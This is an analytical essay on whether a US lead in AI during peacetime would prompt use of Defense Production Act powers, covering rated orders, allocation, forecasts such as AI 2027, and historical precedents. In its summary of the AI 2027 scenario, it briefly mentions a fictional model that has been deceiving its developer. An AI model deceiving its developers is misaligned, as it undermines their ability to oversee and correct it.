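# Whether a Peacetime AI Capability Lead Would Trigger Wartime Production Powers

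## What wartime production powers are and why an AI lead might call for them

Wartime production powers are the legal powers a government uses to direct private industry toward military output. The mildest let it require a manufacturer to report what it can make. Stronger ones let it move military orders to the front of a factory's queue or ration a scarce metal. The strongest let it take over a plant or fix prices and wages across the economy. In the United States, most of the current powers are in the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. Presidents have also used the act outside wartime. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives examples ranging from expanding missile production to speeding up deliveries of baby formula.

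Suppose that in peacetime, American firms have AI far better than anything a rival has. It has produced working designs for a cheap missile interceptor and for a factory that could make thousands of them a month. The designs protect no one until somebody builds the interceptors, and civilian companies own nearly everything needed to build them, including the plants, the chip lines, and much of the power supply. Those companies have signed contracts with other customers, many of whom pay well. Would Washington use wartime production powers to make the companies put its work first, even without an attack?

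An AI lead might prompt a government to use wartime production powers because the lead may not last. Rivals copy, steal and catch up, while factories and missile stockpiles stay useful after the lead is gone. A government that believes this wants to use its lead to build them quickly. If a rival is ahead, the same reasoning applies, and the government has more to fear.

The US government might also choose not to use these powers, since it can simply pay for what it needs. If a chipmaker will move the Pentagon up the queue for a 30 percent premium, the government doesn't need a statute to compel it. Compulsion helps only where money works too slowly because capacity is fixed for the next year or two, other buyers have already signed contracts, and the supplier would face lawsuits for breaking those contracts. Advanced chips and power grid connections plausibly fit that description, but many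 other things a buildout needs probably don't.

### Lead, shock, buildout and peacetime

A state has an AI capability lead when the state or firms within it have AI much more capable than any rival's. If private companies hold the lead, the government may not control it or even fully understand it.

A capability shock is evidence, public or secret, that someone can now do something militarily important, and it comes without an attack on anyone. The first Soviet atomic test in 1949 was a capability shock, and so was the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. A lead that grows a little each month for years may never cause a shock, and people can also be shocked by evidence they have misread, when there is no real lead.

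A military buildout is a rapid expansion of factories, power supply, and chip and weapons production for military use. Data centers that companies build to sell AI to other businesses don't count, however large, though a government could later claim part of their output.

"Peacetime" here means the absence of an armed attack by, or open war with, the rival at issue. The term needs defining because the United States was not at peace in the ordinary sense in 2026. It fought Iran, and The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reports that the war strained American stocks of munitions, including interceptor missiles. In a June 11 memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, President Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" and invoked the DPA, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump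 invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. If the rival is China, the United States still counts as at peace despite the war with Iran. But depleted stocks explain most of the government's pressure on missile makers in 2026, so the episode can't be read as a response to a technological race.

### Six levels of intervention

People who argue about "using the Defense Production Act" often have very different things in mind. A survey form and a soldier at the factory gate both count as state power over industry, and a prediction about one tells you little about the other. The powers sort roughly by how hard they press on a firm:

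1. Demands for information. The government makes firms report on their capacity, suppliers or technology. In November 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) and the Department of Commerce announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what holds back industrial 3D printing in defense work, Newsroom America reported.
2. Priority ratings. A mark on an order obliges the supplier to fill it before unrated work. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, counted 515 rated orders and contracts that the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued in about three months during the hurricane season of 2017.
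3. Public money for capacity. The government offers loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments or equipment so that firms build or enlarge plants. In October 2026 President Trump announced plans for up to $150 million for American refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).
4. Allocation of materials and curbs on civilian output. The government decides who may have a scarce material, or how much a firm may make for civilians. In August 2026 the Commerce Department ordered sellers of tungsten scrap and of "black mass", the metal-rich powder left when recyclers shred batteries, to reserve all their monthly sales for American buyers, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explained to clients.
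5. Compulsory orders and plant seizure. The government orders a firm to make a particular thing, or takes over the plant. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to head off a strike, and lost them again within two months when the Supreme Court ruled against him.
6. Controls on prices, wages and labor. In January 1951 the Truman administration froze most prices and wages across the country.

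The levels rank powers by kind, not by the size of their effects. Level 4 includes both Washington's halt to civilian car production, which began in early 1942 and lasted most of the war, and the August 2026 order, which covers two sorts of scrap. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, traces the order to a presidential determination of July 30 under the DPA and notes that the order expires after a year. So a forecast that the government will "reach level 4" over AI could come true with an order that hardly anyone outside one part of the chip trade would notice. A level 2 action could have a much larger effect, such as a top-priority rating on every advanced AI chip made in the country.

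### How a rated order works

Level 2 is used routinely, and it is the power a chipmaker would most likely encounter first. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main scheme, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which has two ratings, DO and DX. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, all DO orders rank equally with one another and ahead of unrated orders. All DX orders rank equally with one another and ahead of both DO and unrated orders. A short code after the rating identifies the program (A1 for military aircraft, A7 for defense electronics) but doesn't affect priority. A Commerce Department directive, which can tell a firm to do or stop doing something specific, outranks even a DX order.

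A supplier that receives a rated order generally has to accept it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016), the firm must accept or reject a DO order in writing within fifteen working days and a DX order within ten, and must give reasons for a rejection. It may not charge more or set harsher terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) makes explicit that the firm doesn't have to offer a discount.

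A firm may refuse an order on only a few grounds. It may refuse if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, if it doesn't supply the item, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. The own-use exception wasn't written with AI in mind, but a developer that keeps its best model in-house and has never sold access to it might argue that the exception covers the model. That argument would be weak, because Commerce can override any of these refusals by directing the firm to accept the order.

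A firm can't refuse a rated order because its order book is full. If the only way to meet the rated order's delivery date is to delay an unrated order, the firm must do so, even if that means diverting goods already in process or ready to ship, but only as far as the date requires. A firm that can fit both orders in need not change its schedule, and the government may not use a rating to get goods sooner than it needs them or in larger quantities than it needs.

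A firm filling a rated order must also place rated orders with its suppliers for the items it needs to fill that order, and those suppliers must do the same with theirs. In the regulation's example, a company with a DO-rated order for a navigation system must put the same DO rating on its order for semiconductors. Only purchases under $125,000, the threshold since the 2024 update, can go unrated.

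Customers whose orders are delayed would normally sue for breach of contract. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection against claims*, however, a person who complies with the government's order is not liable for damages or penalties that result "directly or indirectly" from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. For willful violation of the DPA, *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), from the American chip foundry SkyWater Technology (a foundry makes chips to other companies' designs), lists a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. It adds that the government may ask a court to make a supplier stop all other work until the rated orders are done. For a plant that costs billions, such an injunction is a much greater threat than the fine.

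### A chipmaker with a full order book

A hypothetical foundry can process 10,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month and has sold all of them for the next year. Unrated commercial orders take 9,000 a month, mostly for a cloud company's AI chips. The other 1,000 are for radar chips under a DO order. The Pentagon then places a DX order for 3,000 wafers a month over four months, for a chip the foundry already sells.

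The foundry has ten working days to reply, and it can't refuse the order just because it's sold out. It accepts, and cuts its commercial work from 9,000 wafers a month to 6,000. The radar order is unaffected because the foundry has room for both rated orders. If the Pentagon had asked for 9,500 wafers a month, the commercial work would have stopped and the radar order would have fallen to 500. If an earlier DX order had taken up 8,000 a month, the new one wouldn't have fit, and the foundry would have had to reject the requested dates and offer the earliest ones it could meet.

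The Pentagon pays what a commercial buyer would pay for a comparable order. The foundry also places DX orders with its suppliers of silicon, gases and packaging, so some of those suppliers' other customers have to wait longer. The cloud company ends up 12,000 wafers short and cannot claim damages from the foundry.

But the foundry still makes 10,000 wafers a month. A rating changes which orders are filled first but doesn't increase output. If the foundry wants another lithography machine to serve the new demand, it can't automatically put the DX rating on that purchase, because the rules require separate authority for production equipment. Somebody also has to pay for the machine, which falls under level 3. A buildout lasting more than a few months would therefore probably require both levels 2 and 3.

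The rating also binds only suppliers in the United States. For help from firms abroad, the Pentagon relies on bilateral supply arrangements. The nine countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security added to its list of partners in 2024 include Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan, whose foundries make a large share of the world's most advanced chips. Electricity falls under the Department of Energy's own version of the rated-order system, and the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) set up another, modeled on it, in December 2026. A government that wanted to rush an AI data center into military service would have to work with at least two sets of rules.

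### What is left of the Defense Production Act

The act now has three titles in effect. Title I (levels 2 and 4) lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require firms to fill rated orders first. It excludes employment contracts, so the government can't assign workers to a firm. Title III (level 3) authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, subsidies and equipment for firms that expand capacity. The president generally first signs a determination that an item is essential to national defense and that industry won't supply it in time. Title VII contains definitions and several other powers, including the power to obtain information from any person by regulation or subpoena (level 1). It also lets competitors coordinate under government-approved voluntary agreements and gives them a legal defense against antitrust claims.

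The act's definition of "national defense" covers energy production, space, homeland security and critical infrastructure as well as military production, as Levin told Congress. A power plant that supplies an AI data center fits that definition fairly easily.

The original act went much further. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of its seven titles lapse in 1953: Title II, the power to requisition property; Title IV, price and wage ceilings; Title V, the settlement of labor disputes; and Title VI, controls on consumer and real-estate loans. The act lost the seizure half of level 5 with Title II, and level 6 with Titles IV and V. Credit controls fit none of the six levels neatly but are closest to level 6. Some level 5 power survives under separate conditions in other statutes, notably the Selective Service Act of 1948. A president would need new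 authority from Congress for most of level 6.

Even the surviving titles are mostly temporary. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times and has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), written in August, gave September 30, 2026 as the next expiry date for most of the act. The administration was still announcing uses of the act in October and issuing rules under it in December.

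### Three answers

One view, the emergency view, is that an AI lead would trigger the upper levels of these powers. Officials who saw that either side had pulled clearly ahead would treat it as a national emergency and move to allocate chips and electricity and compel firms that resisted. The attack view is that governments talk about mobilization for years but take control of factories only after somebody attacks them. Until then, they would not use levels 5 and 6 and would make almost no use of level 4.

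The routine view is based on the government's constant use of the lower levels. Grabow (2026), a critic of the practice, puts this most bluntly in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. He calls the act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that administrations of both parties have used to subsidize favored industries. If that is right, the government would treat AI with as little fuss as it has treated refineries and minerals, using surveys, some rated orders and some money.

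These views conflict less than they seem to, because the routine view could be right about levels 1 to 3 while the attack view is right about levels 5 and 6. They mainly disagree about level 4, compulsory orders at level 5, and whether anyone would use level 2 on a scale large enough to do harm.

History offers evidence on whether an AI lead would trigger wartime production powers. If the Soviet bomb and Sputnik led to little more than bigger budgets, that weakens the emergency view, which holds that an alarming lead would be enough. If Washington was already prioritizing orders and taking over plants before Pearl Harbor, that weakens the attack view, which holds that the country would have to be attacked first. The law also matters, because a president who has only an alarming intelligence report cannot use a power that requires a declared war. It also matters who holds the lead, since panic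 over a rival's lead is much easier to imagine than panic over one's own. The last factor is price. If the companies with the chips and electricity would sell to the Pentagon willingly and soon enough, the routine view, which holds that ordinary purchasing would suffice, largely holds because the government would have no one to compel.

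## The view that a clear AI lead would be treated as a national emergency

The best-known supporters of the emergency view are forecasters, and at least one of them wishes he were wrong. Their argument needs four premises:

1. American leaders come to believe that advanced AI could decide a war.
2. They think a rival is close behind them, or ahead.
3. They think private companies left to themselves will build too slowly.
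4. They accept what it costs to step in, in money, lawsuits and votes.

If all four steps hold, the government has a reason to use wartime production powers without waiting for an attack. But someone can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion. For example, if each step had a hypothetical 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41 percent.

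Most of these forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people, or superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person.

### Leaders who react late

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read version of the forecast in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He stresses that this is a prediction, not a recommendation. He thinks officials won't leave superintelligence to a startup once they understand what it can do.

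He expects them to come to understand it the way they came to understand Covid. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in government took the virus seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of GDP. He thinks each year's AI models will be more startling than the last until something changes the consensus, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons, an AI that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs. He expects people in the Pentagon and Congress to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project. He thinks this will happen even without a major war, so his forecast covers peacetime in the sense used here.

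Aschenbrenner's Covid parallel is weaker than it looks. By mid-March 2020 the virus was already killing Americans, so Congress was reacting to actual harm, whereas an AI lead is only a warning of harm. His other parallel, the atomic bomb, has a similar problem. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, and the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. By Aschenbrenner's own account, the full-scale effort began in December 1941, the month of Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt had approved a bigger program that October, so the attack doesn't fully explain the expansion. Still, the US government took more than two years to act on a correct warning, even with a war under way in Europe.

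Aschenbrenner expects "a more suave orchestration" than nationalization. In his account, the labs, the cloud companies and the government form something like a joint venture through defense contracts, the labs "voluntarily" merge, and Congress pays for the chips and power. He compares the result to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. This arrangement relies on level 3 money and ordinary purchasing, and he never mentions the DPA. But he also expects the project's leaders to put the economy on a "wartime footing" to make hundreds of millions of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. That would seem to require level 2 ratings, and probably level 4 allocation as well. He thinks the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s and need replacing, which would be a military buildout by any definition.

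### A rival close behind

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is more specific about the law. It tells a month-by-month story, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. The government begins with contracts. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a model only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and a cabinet member raises nationalization. The president's advisers reply that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for tighter security requirements. China then steals the model. Even then, the government uses no production powers and responds only with cyberattacks on DeepCent and by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

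In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the DPA first comes up in August 2027, when AI systems are doing most of the work of AI research and China is about two months behind. The White House draws up a contingency plan to take the data centers of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain if the American lead is threatened. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 percent to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent. So in the most detailed version of the emergency view, the government responds to a clear lead by drawing up a plan that it does not carry out.

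The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and the government never carries out the plan. In the other, OpenBrain slows down to deal with a model that has been deceiving it, and DeepCent catches up. Because the lead is slipping away, the president uses the DPA in November 2027. He effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain.

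The November merger also depends on the companies' consent. Their leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments and positions in the merged organization. According to the story, the August plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if they resisted. Taking the data centers by force would be level 5, but the November merger is closer to a level 4 reallocation that the owners have already agreed to.

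*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a legal way to reach much the same result. The president would use the DPA to make companies accept defense contracts (level 2) and to control who gets computing resources (level 4). If the government's project took enough of the chips, nobody else could train a leading model, and the government would not need to nationalize any companies. In both versions, though, the powers move computing from one AI company to another without adding missile plants or chip production lines.

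The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on the security side of trade with China, has made a broader proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission specifically recommends that Congress give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

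The contracts are public funding, which is roughly level 3, and the rating is level 2. The Commission did not ask for allocation, seizure or price controls. But the rating would apply very broadly, because "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could mean chips, servers, transformers, gas turbines and cooling equipment. Orders for AI data centers would have equal priority with orders for the weapons programs that already have the top rating, and would go ahead of all others. The Commission wanted these measures in order to develop AGI, at a time when no one yet had a lead to exploit.

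Congress doesn't appear to have acted on either request, even though The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* credited the idea to Congress itself. The closest follow-ups are two much smaller proposals for the next annual defense bill, listed in *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) by With Honor, a group that backs military veterans in Congress. One would add China's progress toward AGI to a yearly Pentagon report, and the other would make the Pentagon's AI office responsible for threats from AGI. Neither would require anything of a manufacturer, so both fall short of level 1.

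The Commission's case relies heavily on the second premise. Its report, as quoted by The Decoder, called the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist who covers the AI race, called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare". *Against Aschenbrenner* objects instead that this kind of writing helps create the race it claims to describe. If officials hear often enough that AI is a contest for national survival, they may start behaving as if it were. This is plausible, since Vice President JD Vance has told an interviewer that he read *AI 2027*. Such an effect would be a reason to dislike the forecast, but if anything it would make the forecast more likely to come true.

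A bigger difficulty is that a clear lead makes premise 2 less plausible, because the further ahead the United States is, the harder it is to believe that a rival is close. Aschenbrenner answers that China can steal a model in an afternoon, so no lead is safe. That may be right, but a government that believed it would spend first on security at the labs, such as guards and background checks, which don't require production powers.

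### Whether private building is too slow

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, that AI will speed up thinking before it speeds up building. Once a company has trained a powerful AI, it can run millions of copies at once, but even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. Better AI would therefore create a need for factories, because designs would accumulate faster than anyone could make them.

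Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to catch up in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, watching through phone cameras and telling each person what to do next. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold by bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones (a factor of two), running firms better (three), and moving office workers into manual jobs (two). In the second stage, robots build more robots. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, and they tentatively estimate a doubling time of about a year with current physical technology and plenty of AI labor. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates a similar doubling time for a fully automated economy, using government tables of what each industry buys from every other. The last stage is nanotechnology, with very small machines that might double in number within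 days or weeks.

The tenfold figure matters most here because the first stage needs no new robots and could come soonest. It's also shaky, since good firms are more productive partly because they have better equipment, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge, and AI advice doesn't supply equipment.

If Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* is even roughly right about robots, delay would be a serious disadvantage. With output doubling every year, a country that starts a year late has half its rival's industry at every later date, until something stops the growth. A government that believed this would not want to wait a year while a chip plant served its existing customers. The paper also discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

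But factories like these would also be extremely profitable, so investors might build them without the government ordering them to. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, starts buying car plants in early 2028 to make robots. A tenth of the American car industry might produce 100,000 robots a month. The company can pay with a fraction of a percent of its shares, and the plants' owners are "falling over themselves" to join in. In the other ending, the government waives regulations in special economic zones and Wall Street invests trillions. Industry expands enormously in both endings without the government forcing manufacturers to do anything.

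Computing power and electricity are better candidates for compulsion. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI what a national project could do by the end of 2027. They based its budget on past projects at their peaks, when the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo took 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. They assumed that the government would spend the larger amount each year for three years, with a fifth going to things other than hardware, and that a dollar would buy 30 percent more computing each year. Running all the chips this money bought for 100 days would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations.

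Their second method projects Nvidia's American sales forward and pools the chips, which gives the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settle on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of trend.

About one of those two years comes just from pooling chips. Companies would have bought most of them anyway, but putting them under one organization would give the largest project four or five times the computing it would otherwise have. Much of what a national project adds is therefore level 4 reallocation. Its spending would add less now than when Berg and Ho wrote, because private firms have since invested on a similar or larger scale.

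Berg and Ho bring in the DPA to explain how the project could get enough electricity. They calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts in one place, more than New York City's average use. Past power plants above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build. But companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use priority ratings (level 2) to put the project's orders first, much as the Manhattan Project had its own top rating. Alternatively, it could expand a site already under construction, at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and requisition the rest of the power from nearby plants. They estimate that this extra power would be around 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. However, the DPA no longer covers requisition, so the government would have to use a level 4 allocation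 or some other law.

Berg and Ho's estimate of 7.4 gigawatts may well be too low. By their own server figure, 27 million actual H100s would draw about 34 gigawatts. They reach the lower number by assuming that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient every year and that the cluster runs at 40 percent utilization. But a chip doing 40 percent of its theoretical maximum arithmetic in a training run still draws most of its full power. If the real requirement is much higher, the planned gas plants wouldn't cover it, and emergency powers over electricity would matter more than Berg and Ho suggest.

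They assume funding and political support, and they say plainly that they aren't predicting a national project. Their estimate is decent evidence that the powers could speed things up by a year or two, but it isn't evidence of whether a president would use them.

The third premise is therefore the most important. Leaders could accept the first two, be very frightened, and still respond with larger contracts. They would move to level 4 or 5 only if they believed that money wouldn't work fast enough. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, and that governments mostly remain customers for all of them. That is true in peacetime, but Washington rationed steel during the Second World War, so a government can stop being just a customer. It is unclear whether an AI lead could make officials feel the same urgency without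 a war.

The response also depends on what frightens the government. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that people would be scared of AI hacking before they were scared of AI bioterrorism. A government worried about hacking would want software fixed and perhaps more chips to run defensive AI, but it would have no obvious use for a thousand new machine shops. An AI-designed missile interceptor would be a much better argument for the upper levels, but forecasters don't generally expect the first shock to be of that kind.

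### What it would cost to step in

A national AI project would not have to be ruinously expensive. Even at $244 billion a year, Epoch's version would take no larger a share of the economy than the Apollo program did. That comparison does not cover the trillions Aschenbrenner envisions, which he accepts Congress would have to approve.

For the upper levels, money is probably the smaller obstacle. In *AI 2027*, the president hesitates because his advisers think the government would ruin OpenBrain, the company it depends on. He also presides over a stock market boom, and the public dislikes AI, with OpenBrain's net approval around minus 40 percent. Voters who resent AI companies might welcome a government takeover, but they might not want the government to give the country's data centers to the largest one.

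### The forecasts as of December 2026

The main predictions aren't due yet. Aschenbrenner expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and it has. The government project he predicted is due in 2027 or 2028. In December 2026 the leading labs were still separate companies, and Congress had not appropriated trillions for chips and power. A two-year scorecard of his forecasts, also titled *Situational Awareness*, puts his AGI date at the early end of the range of forecasts but finds that other forecasters' dates have been moving toward his.

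*AI 2027* makes more predictions that can be checked. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), credits it with foreseeing how quickly coding agents took over in early 2026. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress, found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" a year later. Political events have moved more slowly than the scenario predicted, at least in China. It had Beijing begin nationalizing its AI research in mid-2026 and sending most new chips to a single site, but no such centralization had become public by December. This matters for premise 2 because China's centralized effort is much of what scares Washington in the scenario.

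The *AI 2027* team has changed its dates more than once. Its members have stressed that 2027 was only their single most likely year for AGI when they published in April 2025, and that their medians were later. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could do all the coding work of a top engineer was 2030. In July 2025 they pushed the median back by a year and a half. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. AI Futures Project published another update in April 2026, and by FutureSearch's account the two "snapped back" toward their earlier, shorter timelines.

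If events moved at 65 percent of the scenario's pace from April 2025, the DPA contingency plan would slip from August 2027 to about November 2028, and the forced sale of computing power would slip to the spring of 2029, after a new president had taken office. This adjustment is crude because governments don't act at the pace of AI benchmarks. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against the AI company Anthropic in a dispute over contract terms, more than a year before anyone does so in the scenario.

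## The view that nothing short of an attack would be enough

A president risks little by threatening one company. Rationing chips across an industry, taking over a plant or freezing wages is much riskier, and people who hold this view think no president will take that risk before fighting starts. Their claim covers levels 5 and 6, and level 4 actions large enough for a whole industry to notice. It doesn't rule out small orders like the one on tungsten scrap and black mass. The fighting need not be on American soil, since Truman froze prices and wages seven months into the Korean War.

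### Who objects, and what silences them

If the government reserved half of the country's new AI chips for designing weapons and running arms factories, the cloud companies would know that day how many chips they had lost and could calculate their value. Their customers, their shareholders and the members of Congress with data centers in their districts would soon hear about it. The benefit would be much harder to see. The chips might lead to more interceptors, which might deter a war, but that war might never have happened anyway. Arms makers would gain, but they would be just as happy with a bigger contract.

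Before an attack, anyone who stands to lose can reasonably ask for proof of the danger. After one, few people still doubt it, and a company that complains about lost chips while soldiers are dying looks selfish.

Something like this happened on a small scale in California in 2024, when the legislature passed a bill meant to stop large AI models from causing catastrophes that hadn't yet happened. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the bill united companies protecting their interests with scholars who found its justification unconvincing. The governor vetoed it. Chip rationing would take much more from the companies than the bill would have.

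### What Higgs found about crises

The historical case rests largely on the work of Robert Higgs, an economic historian and libertarian critic of big government. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he argues that federal power grew in spurts, during the two world wars and the Great Depression. After each crisis it shrank, but not to the level it would have been at without the crisis. He calls this the ratchet effect. His evidence is a set of case histories starting in the 1890s, along with measures of the government's size. According to the Independent Institute, where he is a senior fellow, the government of the 1980s was three to six times its size in 1900 by these measures.

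The wartime cases fit the attack view well. Federal spending was under 2 percent of national output in 1914. Higgs recounts in a later essay for the Independent Institute that after the United States entered the First World War, the federal government took over the railroads, telephones and telegraphs and set up more than 5,000 mobilization agencies. It had scrapped most of the controls by the end of 1920. In the Second World War it seized more than 60 industrial facilities (level 5), mostly to settle labor disputes on terms the unions wanted. So even in a total war, the government seldom had to seize a plant because its owner refused to make weapons.

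Higgs thinks conscription made wartime production powers acceptable. Once a government has forced young men into the army, a factory owner has trouble arguing that his property deserves more protection than their lives. Justice Hugo Black made a similar argument in 1942, when he wrote that Congress could draft men for battle and that its power to draft businesses to support them "can be no less." Higgs wasn't writing about AI, but his argument is easy to extend to it. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and a lead in AI gives it no obvious reason to start another. Without a draft, a president who wanted to ration chips couldn't justify it by pointing to conscripted soldiers.

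His account also gives a financial reason to expect restraint. Controls let a government take what it needs without outbidding everyone else, and Higgs doubts that Washington could have paid for the Second World War at market prices. Military spending peaked at over 41 percent of national output. Epoch AI's hypothetical national AI project would take about a fiftieth of that share, which the Treasury could afford. In *Until it's Over, Over There*, Hugh Rockoff finds that even in the First World War, American munitions output responded mainly to financial incentives, and that the official priorities system (roughly level 2) probably came too late to matter much. But the Wilson administration used controls anyway, so Rockoff's findings are only weak evidence that a president would not use them.

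Higgs's thesis is about crises in general, though, so it doesn't show that an attack is necessary. The Great Depression enlarged the government enormously without any enemy. A crisis isn't always enough, either. In the depression of the 1890s, unemployment reached 18 percent and jobless men marched on Washington, but President Cleveland refused them federal relief because he thought the Constitution left it to local government and charity. Officials' and voters' beliefs about what government may do seem to matter about as much as how frightened they are.

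The dates also count against this view. In September 1940, after the fall of France but fifteen months before Pearl Harbor, Congress passed a peacetime draft law that let the president requisition supplies and take over the plants of firms that refused. Granting a level 5 power isn't the same as using it, but Congress didn't wait for an attack on the United States before granting this one.

The ratchet effect also weakens the attack view over time. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs 2009) describes how emergency laws and agencies outlast the emergency and how the public gets used to them. The DPA itself is left over from the Korean War, so a president who wanted to allocate chips in 2026 did not need the new law that a president would have needed in 1949.

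### Focusing events

Political scientists who study how issues reach the top of a government's agenda make a more general version of the argument. John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that big changes come when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and a favorable political mood coincide, and that such chances pass quickly. A disaster can create one, but Kingdon found that disasters rarely do so alone and mostly strengthen a worry people already had.

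In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, largely by tracking what people told Congress in hearings afterward. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 is one of his clearest cases. Oil-spill bills had been stuck in Congress for more than a decade, but Congress passed a law within a year and a half of the spill. Hurricanes produced much less change than earthquakes, apparently because earthquakes had an organized community of scientists and engineers with proposals ready.

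This research supports the idea that officials put off hard decisions until something happens, but it doesn't show that this has to be an attack. Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes sudden, rare events that reveal the possibility of greater harm later, as well as those that do harm themselves, so an alarming AI demonstration could qualify. His cases mostly ended in new safety rules or spending, which are much less drastic than seizing a factory.

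In the 1970s, Americans accepted controls of the kind found at levels 6 and 4 without having been attacked. In August 1971, President Nixon froze wages and prices for 90 days. The country was fighting in Vietnam, but he was responding to inflation and a run on the dollar. In November 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, Congress ordered the president to allocate crude oil and fuel. Neither measure was meant to produce weapons, so neither counts as a use of wartime production powers. In both cases people could already see the harm at the supermarket or the gas pump, so public acceptance probably requires harm that ordinary people have felt. An attack causes that kind of harm most reliably, but a lead in AI doesn't cause it unless the data centers cause blackouts.

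A president can also bargain with objectors instead of silencing them. The American military budget more than tripled in 1950, an increase usually attributed to the shock of the Korean War. Benjamin Fordham, in *Building the Cold War Consensus*, gives more weight to a domestic bargain in which the Truman administration gave up much of its domestic program to get conservatives to fund its foreign policy. If a president can win over opponents this way, a shock matters less. But that bargain was over a budget, and a company about to lose its chips would probably demand more than a senator does.

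### A lead that shows itself slowly

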